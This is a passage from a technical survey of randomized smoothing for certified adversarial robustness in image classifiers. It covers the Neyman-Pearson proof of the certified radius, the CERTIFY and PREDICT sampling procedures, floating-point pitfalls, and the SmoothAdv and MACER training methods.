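With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A. Since the bell curve is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

The shorter formula is also safe with more than two classes. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, so the radius is either exact or too small.

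For the example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.64. The full formula gives R = 0.25 × 2.93 = 0.73. If we know only that p_B is at most 0.1, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

### Proof for two classes

Suppose f returns only blue or red, and returns blue on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. These copies form a Gaussian cloud around x. Adding a perturbation δ to x shifts the cloud by δ without changing its shape. The smoothed classifier still returns blue at x + δ if f returns blue on more than half of the shifted cloud.

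All we know about f is that blue covers a share p_A of the original cloud. The blue region could have any shape, so we look for the one that covers the least of the shifted cloud. If even that shape covers more than half of it, the prediction is safe.

Start by comparing the densities of the two clouds at a point z. Let s be the position of z along the direction of δ, measured from x, so that x itself has s = 0 and x + δ has s = ‖δ‖. Dividing the density of the shifted cloud by that of the original gives

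exp((s‖δ‖ − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²)

Every other coordinate of z cancels out. The ratio rises steadily with s and is the same everywhere on a plane perpendicular to δ.

The worst case is the f that an opponent would choose if blue had to cover a share p_A of the original cloud. Each blue point counts towards that share according to its density in the original cloud, and it helps the defender according to its density in the shifted one. The opponent would therefore start with the points where the ratio of shifted density to original density is lowest, which are the points furthest back in the direction opposite to δ. Moving forward from there, the opponent would make points blue until they covered p_A of the original cloud, and make the rest red. The resulting blue region is a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary, and the boundary is perpendicular to δ.

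The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about statistical tests, confirms that no other region does more damage. Let H be the half-space, k the density ratio on its boundary, and U any other region that covers at least p_A of the original cloud. Write P for a region's share of the original cloud and P′ for its share of the shifted one. The points where U and H overlap contribute equally to both regions, so only the rest matters. Points in U but outside H have a ratio above k, and points in H have a ratio of at most k. It follows that

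P′(U) − P′(H) = P′(U outside H) − P′(H outside U)
≥ k × (P(U outside H) − P(H outside U))
= k × (P(U) − P(H)) ≥ 0

The lemma was originally used to decide which of two distributions a sample came from. The best test with a given rate of false alarms also divides the possible samples by their density ratio. An attacker who wants to change the vote faces the same problem, because the attack can change f's votes only to the extent that noisy copies of the two images can be told apart.

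The rest is a calculation with a one-dimensional bell curve. In the original cloud, s has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the half-space that covers a share p_A consists of the points with s ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the shifted cloud, s has mean ‖δ‖, and the same half-space covers

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This share exceeds one half exactly when the expression in the outer brackets is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This condition does not depend on the direction of δ, so the radius is the same in all directions.

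The worst case is the straight boundary from the earlier picture in the plane. There, we could use the 90% blue share to calculate that the boundary was 0.64 away, but only by assuming it was straight. The proof shows that we don't need this assumption, because g is at least as robust with any other boundary that gives a 90% share, however many dimensions the image has.

With more than two classes, we apply the lemma twice. The top class loses most if it occupies a half-space behind x, relative to the direction of the attack, and its new share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The runner-up gains most if it occupies a half-space ahead of x, and its new share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). These bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = R. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.73 can bring both classes to 43%, leaving 14% for the others.

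### A second proof from the slope of the smoothed score

Theorem 1 also follows from a limit on how fast the vote can change as the image moves. Cohen and colleagues credit this more general result to two later papers of 2019, one by Salman and colleagues and one by Levine, Singla and Feizi. Let h be any function that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be the average of h(x + ε) over the Gaussian noise. Then, for any two images x and x′,

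|Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x′))| ≤ ‖x − x′‖/σ

In other words, Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ.

One way to prove it is to look at a very small step in some direction. Differentiating the Gaussian density shows that ĥ changes at the rate

(1/σ²) × average of h(x + ε) × s

where s is now the component of the noise in that direction. Suppose ĥ(x) = p. Among all functions h with average p, the rate is greatest for the one that equals 1 where s is largest and 0 elsewhere, so a half-space is again the extreme case. For this function, the rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the rate at which Φ⁻¹(ĥ) changes is at most the product of the two, and φ cancels to leave 1/σ.

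Theorem 1 follows from taking h to be 1 where f returns the top class and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ is the probability of that class, and doing the same for the runner-up. In the example, the two values of Φ⁻¹ start at 1.28 and −1.64, a gap of 2.93. Moving the image by a distance r lowers the upper value by at most r/σ and raises the lower one by at most r/σ, so the gap shrinks by at most 2r/σ, which is 4r here. The gap therefore cannot close before r = 2.93/4 = 0.73.

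The transformation Φ⁻¹ gives a much larger radius for confident votes because it accounts for the probability changing more slowly near 0 or 1. Without it, the radius would have to be calculated from the steepest possible slope of ĥ, about 0.4/σ, which occurs only when p is one half. This would give a radius of 0.53 in the example, and never more than 1.25σ, even for a unanimous vote.

The constant 1/σ depends only on the noise, unlike the Lipschitz bounds on the network itself. Because h may also take values between 0 and 1, such as a network's output probability, the bound applies to the soft-smoothed classifier, which averages those probabilities over noise. This classifier is differentiable and so more convenient for training.

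A bound of this form limits the smoothed score itself as well as which class wins. If the score is p at x, at distance r from x it lies between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses this to bound how much an attacker can raise the error rate of a substitute for the certificate that needs less computation.

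### Where the older bounds lost distance

With σ = 0.5, the three formulas give the following radii:

| Derivation | p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.05 | p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 | p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Theorem 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.16 |

The classifier g is the same in every row, so the gains in radius come entirely from the mathematics. PixelDP's radius grows least as the vote becomes more decisive, because of the limit on β.

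The half-space calculation shows how pessimistic the PixelDP bound is. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.24 can lower the top class from 90% to 79% and raise the runner-up from 5% to 12%, whereas the PixelDP limits for the two classes meet at 28%. Most of the loss comes from the rule for Gaussian noise. For β = 1 and a perturbation of this length, the rule sets γ to 0.143, but the definition of differential privacy already holds with a γ of about 0.005. With the smallest valid γ at each distance and β = 1, the same argument would certify a radius of 0.52.

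Li and colleagues lost less, since their formula for the divergence between two Gaussian clouds is exact. They still lost some because they summarised the difference between the clouds in a single number for each λ, whereas the Neyman-Pearson argument uses the density ratio at every point. In a later version of their paper, they acknowledged that Theorem 1 gives a larger radius but argued that their analysis extends more easily to other norms.

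The two older approaches are still useful when the density ratio is too complicated to handle. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify classifiers against an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the test image. Their smoothing procedure draws random subsets of the training set and adds noise to images and labels. This makes a direct Neyman-Pearson calculation impractical, so they bound divergences for each part separately and combine the results.

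Rényi divergences are useful here because they combine easily across independent parts. Hockey-stick divergences can recover the tight certificate. For a given β, the hockey-stick divergence between two distributions is the smallest γ that satisfies the privacy inequality. The inequality that Lecuyer and colleagues chose could therefore have given a tight radius, and the looseness came from how they bounded it.

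### What tightness means

Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, when p_A + p_B is at most 1, no formula based on σ, p_A and p_B alone can give a larger certified radius than Theorem 1. For every perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has exactly these probabilities at x, but its smoothed version no longer returns the top class at x + δ.

The proof builds this classifier from the worst case above. The top class occupies a half-space behind x, the runner-up occupies one ahead of x, and other classes fill the gap between them. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.75 toward the runner-up leaves the top class with 41% and the runner-up with 44%, so the prediction changes. Someone who knew only the probabilities at x could not rule this classifier out.

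The same construction works in every direction, so the set of perturbations that one can certify from these probabilities is exactly a ball. But each direction needs its own worst-case classifier. A classifier built to fail along δ is unaffected by any perturbation at right angles to δ, because the vote shares stay the same. The certificate has to allow for failure in every direction only because one cannot tell from the vote shares which way the boundary faces.

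A particular smoothed classifier may therefore be robust well beyond R. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary lies exactly at distance R, so a slightly longer perturbation in the right direction changes the prediction. At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that no perturbation can fool but whose certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Their construction needs only one input coordinate. Let σ = 1, and let f return red between −0.613 and 0.613 and blue everywhere else. At x = 0, 54% of the noisy copies land outside the red interval, so g returns blue, with a certified radius of 0.1. But the blue share increases as x moves away from 0 in either direction, so g returns blue everywhere. The certificate is small because a point 0.1 away from a straight boundary would also have a 54% share.

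A trained network can fall anywhere between these extremes. Certifying a longer distance for the same network and noise level requires knowing something about f besides p_A and p_B.

Otherwise, a larger radius requires a higher p_A or more noise, but more noise tends to lower p_A because it makes images harder to classify. In the two-class version of the example, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 increases the radius only if f still returns the top class on more than 74% of the noisier copies.

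## 2019: the Monte Carlo procedure and its first results

Using Theorem 1 requires estimating the top-class probability p_A by running the network on noisy copies of the input and counting votes. If the count is too high by luck, the radius will be too large. Cohen and colleagues therefore published two sampling procedures with the theorem. CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, PREDICT returns only a class, and either may abstain. Both limit the chance of a false statement to α, which was 0.001 in nearly all the experiments.

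### CERTIFY, step by step

CERTIFY takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, an image x, the failure probability α and two sample sizes, usually n₀ = 100 and n = 100,000.

1. Add Gaussian noise to n₀ copies of x, run f on each and count the classes. The most common class is the guess, c.
2. Repeat this with n new copies, and let k be the number that f assigns to c.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound p on the probability that f returns c.
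4. If p is above one half, return c and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a statistical method from 1934. For any candidate value of p_A, one can calculate the chance of getting k or more votes out of n. This chance rises with the candidate value, and the bound is the value at which it equals α. The bound has at most probability α of exceeding the true p_A, because that requires an unusually high vote count. This guarantee holds for every n, whereas the usual bell-curve approximation is poor for shares near 100%. The bound is one-sided because only an overestimate of p_A can make a certificate false.

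CERTIFY uses 1 − p, the most that any other class could have, instead of estimating the runner-up's probability p_B. This reduces the formula in Theorem 1 to σΦ⁻¹(p). The substitution can shrink the radius, but Cohen and colleagues observed that the votes against the top class usually go to a single runner-up, so the loss is small in practice. It also makes CERTIFY abstain whenever the top class lacks a majority. If f returned the top class on 45% of the copies and no other class on more than 5%, Theorem 1 would justify a radius of 0.76σ, but CERTIFY would abstain. With n = 100,000, the guessed class needs about 50,500 votes to be certified.

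The two batches must be separate because the winning colour's share of a vote tends to overstate its true probability. Suppose f returns red or blue, each with probability 1/2, so that no radius is justified. With fresh votes, the guessed colour passes step 4 with a probability of at most 0.001. If one used the same 100,000 votes for both steps, the guess would always be the colour that was ahead. A large enough chance lead for either colour would then produce a false certificate, roughly doubling the failure probability.

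A wrong guess in step 1 does not cause this problem. If the true shares are 60% and 40%, a vote of 100 samples picks the wrong class about 2% of the time. That class then gets about 40% of the second batch, so CERTIFY abstains.

### Sample size and the ceiling on the radius

Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the guessed class. The Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.9890, and the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9890) = 0.57. A true share of exactly 99% would give a radius of 0.58, so the sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by only about 0.01. If the same share comes from 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound falls to 0.976 and the radius to 0.49.

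More samples can't raise the radius without limit, even if f never makes a mistake. If the true probability is p, the chance that all n votes agree is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the bound for a unanimous vote:

p = α^(1/n), and therefore R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, p is 0.99993 and R is 3.81σ. No image can get a larger radius at these settings. The following table gives the ceiling for other sample sizes, along with the radii for σ = 0.25:

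| Samples n | Ceiling | Radius if all votes agree, σ = 0.25 | Radius if 99% agree, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 0.58 |

Extra samples mainly help images on which f is almost never wrong. Even when the top class gets 99% of the votes, going from 10,000 samples to a million adds less than 0.03 to the certified radius.

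Because of this ceiling, the curve in nearly every published plot of certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows and then drops straight to zero, at 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1. The drop comes from the sample size. If f returned the same class for every possible image, g would be robust at any distance, but CERTIFY would still certify a radius of only 3.81σ.

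Certifying a radius of 4σ requires α^(1/n) to reach Φ(4) = 0.999968, which takes about 218,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001. Cohen and colleagues give roughly 10⁵, about half the number their formula requires. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million votes. Cutting α from 0.001 to 0.00001 at n = 100,000 lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.68σ, and the certified accuracies in the 2019 experiments hardly depended on α. From 2022 on, researchers looked for ways to certify with fewer samples.

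### PREDICT

In everyday use, a classifier mostly has to return a class, and PREDICT does this with far fewer samples. It runs f on n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the two most common classes. A two-sided binomial test then gives the probability that a fair coin would split that many votes at least as unevenly. If this probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes that all go to two classes, 67 to 33 is the narrowest split for which PREDICT returns a class.

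PREDICT uses the same votes to pick the leader and to test its lead. This is valid because the two-sided test also counts equally uneven results in favour of the other class. Cohen and colleagues rely on a proof by Hung and Fithian (2019) that comparing the leader with the runner-up is sufficient, however many classes there are. The leader can therefore pass without a majority, for example with 40 of 100 votes if the runner-up has 10 and the other 50 are scattered among other classes.

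On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT gave these results:

| Samples n | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples and 15 seconds with 10,000. With the larger sample, abstentions fell by 11 percentage points, while correct answers rose by 4 points and wrong answers by 7, so a small sample loses little accuracy on ordinary images.

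### What the guarantee covers

A certificate from CERTIFY applies to g, which nobody can evaluate exactly. To classify an altered image x + δ, the user runs PREDICT, which collects a new and usually smaller set of votes. If the certificate is valid and δ is shorter than R, g returns the certified class at x + δ, and PREDICT returns a different class with probability at most α. But an attacker can still cause PREDICT to abstain.

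For an image with two possible classes, σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of 90% give a radius of 0.64. A change of size 0.58, nine tenths of that radius, can lower the top-class probability to as little as Φ(0.128), about 55%. The prediction of g stays the same, but PREDICT abstains about 99% of the time with 100 votes, about half the time with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and suggested certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a margin. In the example, the top class keeps at least 60% up to a distance of 0.5 × (1.28 − 0.25) = 0.51. At 60%, PREDICT with 1,000 votes abstains about once in a thousand runs. This smaller radius is the relevant one if abstentions need to be rare, for instance because a person must look at the image after each one.

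The failure probability applies to each input separately. If someone certifies 10,000 images with α = 0.001, at most ten certificates will be false on average, and the output doesn't show which ones. A certificate is false when its lower bound on p_A is above the true value, so the theorem doesn't support the stated radius. There may still be no adversarial example within that radius, because g is often more robust than the theorem guarantees.

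To make all 10,000 certificates hold at once with 99.9% probability, one can divide α by 10,000. At n = 100,000, this lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.60σ and reduces the radius of the image with 99,000 votes by less than 0.01.

The certified accuracy that researchers compute from CERTIFY's output is approximate because it may include a few false certificates. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction that turns a score of 49% on 500 images into a lower bound of about 48%, with 99.9% confidence. They considered the difference negligible and reported uncorrected scores.

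### False certificates from rounding

The proof of Theorem 1 uses real numbers, but computers round every result to a limited number of digits. The errors are only about 10⁻⁸ in the usual format, but they can invalidate a certificate. Voráček and Hein demonstrated this in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) with a classifier for a single pixel. It subtracts 210/255 from the pixel value, adds 210/255 back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly the original value and class 0 otherwise.

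In exact arithmetic, this classifier always returns class 1, but on a computer, rounding changes the last digits of some values. Noisy copies of 210/255 almost always pass the test because they are themselves the rounded results of adding something to 210/255, while noisy copies of 0 pass only 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the vote at 210/255 is unanimous, and the Clopper-Pearson bound gives a radius of 1.9. But g returns class 0 at a pixel value of 0, which is 0.82 away.

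Theorem 1 depends on how much the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap, and after rounding, the two sets of possible values no longer coincide. The effect on a single pixel value is small. For a suitable change of at most 2/255, up to 99% of the noisy values around the original value can also occur around the changed one. But if this applies to half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of the first image could also be a noisy copy of the second is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. The votes around one image then give almost no information about the other, as with the hypercube noise of 2017.

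Voráček and Hein extended the trick to whole images. They sorted 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two classes and built a classifier for them. The standard procedure gives this classifier 100% certified accuracy at radius 3, yet each of these images has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company that knew the test images in advance could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to pass a robustness test.

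To fix this, Voráček and Hein round each noisy pixel to a whole number of brightness steps before f receives it. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, and Theorem 1 holds for any base classifier. To avoid errors in the noise itself, they draw the rounded values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision. On the one-pixel example, the corrected procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is consistent with the class change at 0.82.

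The correction adds almost no time if one draws the noise once and reuses it for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds with the correction and 9.82 seconds without it. Drawing new noise for each image raised the time to 31.7 seconds. Each certificate remains valid with reused noise, but failures on different images are no longer independent, so false certificates may come in clusters.

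For ordinary trained networks, the two procedures gave certified accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other on 500 CIFAR-10 images at all four noise levels. Rounding therefore seems unlikely to have noticeably distorted the published scores, although agreement on a few networks can't rule out exceptions. The correction matters most when the person supplying the classifier has a reason to cheat.

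### The 2019 experiments

Cohen and colleagues used a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) as the base classifier for ImageNet and a 110-layer one for CIFAR-10, both with Gaussian training. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. For each radius, they reported the noise level with the highest certified accuracy. The ImageNet results were:

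| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The summary table in the paper's main text lists σ = 0.50 and 57% accuracy for radius 2.0. This must be a misprint, since the largest radius that can be certified with σ = 0.50 is 1.91, and the paper's detailed results give the values shown here.

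These scores come from 500 images, every hundredth one in the validation set, so a certified accuracy of 49% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

The CIFAR-10 results cover the full test set and show the effect of the noise level more clearly:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
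|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With σ = 1.00, g misclassifies or abstains on more than half of the test set even without an attack. No single classifier has the best figure in every column, and the developer has to choose σ before knowing how large an attack will be. The zeros appear where the radius exceeds the ceiling. With σ = 0.25, a quarter of the images are still certified at a radius of 0.75, but 100,000 votes are too few to certify any image at 1.0.

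Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a single graphics card of the time. At that speed, the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images would take about 64 days, which explains the sample of 500. Certification time is proportional to n and to how long f takes to run once.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing could be compared with other certified defences. The strongest was a relaxation-based method by Wong and colleagues (2018), which trains a network so that its bounds stay tight. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the largest network Wong's group had released, a small residual network, in three versions trained for different attack sizes. Smoothing with the 110-layer network certified more images than any of the three at every radius. With the same small architecture, smoothing still did better at all but the smallest radii.

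The comparison with the same architecture is more informative because it separates the effect of the method from that of network size. Cohen and colleagues attribute the result to the restrictions that Wong's training places on the weights, whereas smoothing leaves the base classifier free to fit noisy images. However, Wong's certificates hold with certainty, while for each image a smoothing certificate holds with 99.9% probability and requires 100,000 runs of the network. Smoothing also did better than two other methods, but its base classifier was larger than the competing networks, so those results are weaker evidence about the methods themselves.

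### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25 to find out how far its robustness extends beyond the certified radius. The attack used the gradient averaging that had broken earlier randomised defences. If a step made the change to the image larger than permitted, the attack scaled the change back.

Among images that g classified correctly with a certified radius R, the attack found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% and within 2R for 53%. For about half of the images, the certified radius is therefore more than half of the true robust distance. For the rest, either the true distance is larger or the attack was too weak to find an example. Part of the gap between the certified radius and the true distance comes from CERTIFY, which replaces p_A with a lower bound and assumes that a single runner-up gets all the remaining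 votes. Better sampling could close that part. The rest depends on the shape of the decision regions, which can't be determined from the vote shares at x.

### Choosing the noise for training

In the main experiments, Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier at the same noise level used for certification. They also tried other training noise levels while keeping σ at 0.50 for prediction. These mismatches lowered certified accuracy, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much.

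Later results on using the same noise level for training and certification are mixed. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) took a CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 1.00 and certified it with σ = 0.80. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 45.9% to 47.0%, and the average certified radius rose from 0.492 to 0.531. They also trained networks with about a third more noise than they used for certification. At a certification σ of 0.50, this raised the average radius from 0.508 to 0.526 but lowered accuracy by seven points. At σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.00, it lowered both measures. Equal noise levels are therefore a reasonable default, but trying a few certification levels on a trained network is worthwhile because it requires no retraining.

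A more basic limitation of Gaussian training is that it optimises the network to classify individual noisy images correctly, without regard to the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training the base classifier to maximise certified accuracy at a chosen radius could work better.

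## 2019 to 2020: training against attacks and for a larger radius

A certificate is available for any base classifier f, but the radius is only useful if f recognises noisy images. The simplest way to achieve this is Gaussian training, which differs from ordinary training only in that the developer adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to each training image. The network is still trained to return the original label.

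Earlier experiments had shown that a network trained only on clean images usually fails under noise. At σ = 0.5, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is about 28 from the original in ℓ2 norm, and training on clean images does little to determine the network's output at that distance.

Gaussian training also has a weakness, because its loss gives the least reward for the improvements that would increase the certified radius most. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of a noisy image. Raising p from 50% to 60% lowers the loss by 0.18, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers it by only 0.10. The certified radius, however, grows by 0.25σ when the share of correct votes rises from 50% to 60%, and by 1.04σ when the share rises from 90% to 99%.

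### Stability training

One early alternative leaves the classification loss on the clean image and adds a penalty that ties the noisy prediction to the clean one. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, designed this method to make networks less sensitive to compression, rescaling and cropping. Li and colleagues used it to train the base classifier for their Rényi-divergence certificate. Their loss is

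L(x, y) + w × D, with D = −(sum over classes j of P_j(x) × log P_j(x + ε))

where L is the ordinary loss on the clean image x with label y, P_j is the probability that the network gives to class j, and w is the weight of the penalty. D is small only if the two predictions agree and are also confident. With two classes, identical predictions of 60% and 40% still give a penalty of 0.67, and the penalty reaches zero only when both predictions put all their weight on the same class.

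Stability training adds little computation, since each image needs just one noisy copy and no attack. Li and colleagues say that it generally works better than Gaussian training, and their plots show a clear gain in certified accuracy. But they label the comparison curve only as "without stability training", so it is unclear whether that network had trained on noise at all. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) provides some independent support. On ImageNet data, stability training matched or beat training on distorted images for specific distortions, and it depended less on the choice of settings, but the paper did not compare certified radii.

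Li and colleagues did not claim that the penalty alone makes a network robust to attacks. Other researchers had already shown that a related method, adversarial logit pairing, fails. That method uses the same kind of penalty, but with an adversarial example in place of the noisy image.

### A smoothed classifier with a gradient

Gaussian and stability training both improve f one noisy image at a time. Training g would be more direct, but the vote count has no useful gradient for training either. A tiny change to the network's weights doesn't change the count unless one of the noisy copies is right at a boundary. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the exact probability p_A does change smoothly with the weights, but one can only estimate it from a finite number of votes, and that estimate changes in jumps.

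The usual way around this is to train the soft-smoothed classifier instead. If F(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, the soft-smoothed classifier is

G(x) = average of F(x + ε)

G remains differentiable when one averages over only a few noisy copies. It has its own certified radius, but researchers use it only for training and then certify the vote of f.

### SmoothAdv

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used G to bring adversarial training to smoothed classifiers. Their method, SmoothAdv, looks for the image x′ that maximises

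−log G_y(x′), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

where y is the correct class and r is the permitted size of the attack. One training step works as follows:

1. For each training image, draw m samples of Gaussian noise.
2. Starting from the image, take T steps in the direction that increases −log of the average of F_y(x′ + ε) over the m samples. If a step leaves the ball of radius r, move back to the ball.
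3. Add the same m noise samples to the altered image and train the network to classify all m results correctly.

Salman and colleagues reuse the same noise samples throughout the attack because this seems to stabilise it. They also try a second method that searches for the closest adversarial example instead of the worst one within a fixed distance.

The loss in step 2 is the logarithm of an averaged probability. Using the average of the logarithms instead leads to a much weaker attack. For example, an attacker might have to choose between two altered images. On image A, the network assigns the correct class a probability of 40% on every noisy copy. On image B, it assigns the correct class 90% on four fifths of the copies and 0.1% on the rest.

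| | Average probability of the correct class | −log of the average | Average of −log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 40% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Image B | 72% | 0.33 | 1.47 |

Image A does more harm to the smoothed classifier, and it has the higher SmoothAdv loss. Image B has the higher averaged loss because a few noisy copies with very large losses dominate the average, even though the correct class still wins easily. SmoothAdv's gradient weights each noisy copy in proportion to the probability that the base classifier still assigns to the correct class, so the attack concentrates on copies that do not yet fool the classifier. Salman and colleagues report that Cohen's group had tried the averaged loss and found it ineffective.

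With m = 1, though, the two losses are identical, and Salman and colleagues used a single noise sample for all their ImageNet training. The gains on ImageNet therefore can't come from averaging the probability first. They probably come from attacking the network at a noisy image instead of the clean one. A comparison on CIFAR-10, where SmoothAdv also used one sample, supports this. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks f at the clean image, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv, even when the researchers added noise to the adversarial examples before training on them.

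Larger values of m tended to raise certified accuracy further on CIFAR-10. This gain may not come entirely from the averaging, because m also sets how many noisy copies of each image the network trains on.

An attacker can also target the vote itself by using Stein's lemma. This formula for the gradient of a smoothed score works even for votes of 0 or 1 and doesn't require the network's gradient. But the attack was weak, and Salman and colleagues suspect that the gradient estimate is too noisy. The formula also gives the gradient with respect to the image, while training needs the gradient with respect to the weights.

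### Gains from SmoothAdv

Salman and colleagues kept the architectures and the certification procedure of Cohen's group, so the differences in certified accuracy come from training. On CIFAR-10, the best networks at each radius scored as follows:

| Radius | Gaussian training | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 40% |
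| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 19% |

The last column adds 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels assigned by an ordinary network. Pre-training on a version of ImageNet with smaller images helped about as much. Both helped mainly at small radii.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 28.6% to 38.2% at radius 1.5, from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. A certificate at radius 1.5 almost covers the change to the panda picture, which had an ℓ2 norm of about 1.52.

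The CIFAR-10 comparison somewhat favours SmoothAdv, because its score at each radius is the best from a grid of 640 combinations of settings, while the Gaussian-trained scores come from four networks. Choosing the best settings on the test set inflates a score, but probably by a few percentage points at most, which is less than the gains of 11 to 16 points.

On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues proved a higher accuracy for their own networks than the Gaussian-trained networks kept under the SmoothAdv attack. The larger certified radius therefore came mainly from classifiers that resist attacks better, not mainly from a tighter bound.

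Training against attacks lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Salman and colleagues describe the drops as small and occasional, which is fair for ImageNet. At σ = 0.50, accuracy there fell from 57% to 54% for the network that Zhai and colleagues later chose as the best. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 65% to 50% for the corresponding network. The attack size r controls the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy at large radii. In one series of CIFAR-10 networks with σ = 0.50, raising r from 0.25 to 2.0 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 65% to 47% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 16% to 27%.

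### MACER

SmoothAdv is slow because every attack step runs the network forwards and backwards on all m copies. Zhai and colleagues dropped the attack and put the certified radius into the loss. Their method is called MACER, for "maximizing the certified radius".

They start by splitting the error. At a target radius, a smoothed classifier fails on an image either because it returns the wrong class or because it returns the right class with too small a radius. MACER has one term for each kind of failure:

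−log G_y(x) + (λσ/2) × max(γ − ξ, 0), with ξ = Φ⁻¹(G_y(x)) − Φ⁻¹(G_b(x))

Here b is the highest-scoring wrong class, λ is the weight of the radius term, and γ sets the target radius, γσ/2. The radius from Theorem 1 is σξ/2 when averaged probabilities replace vote shares, so the second term is λ times the amount by which this radius falls short of the target. The term applies only to images that G classifies correctly, because enlarging the radius is useful only once the network has learned the image's class.

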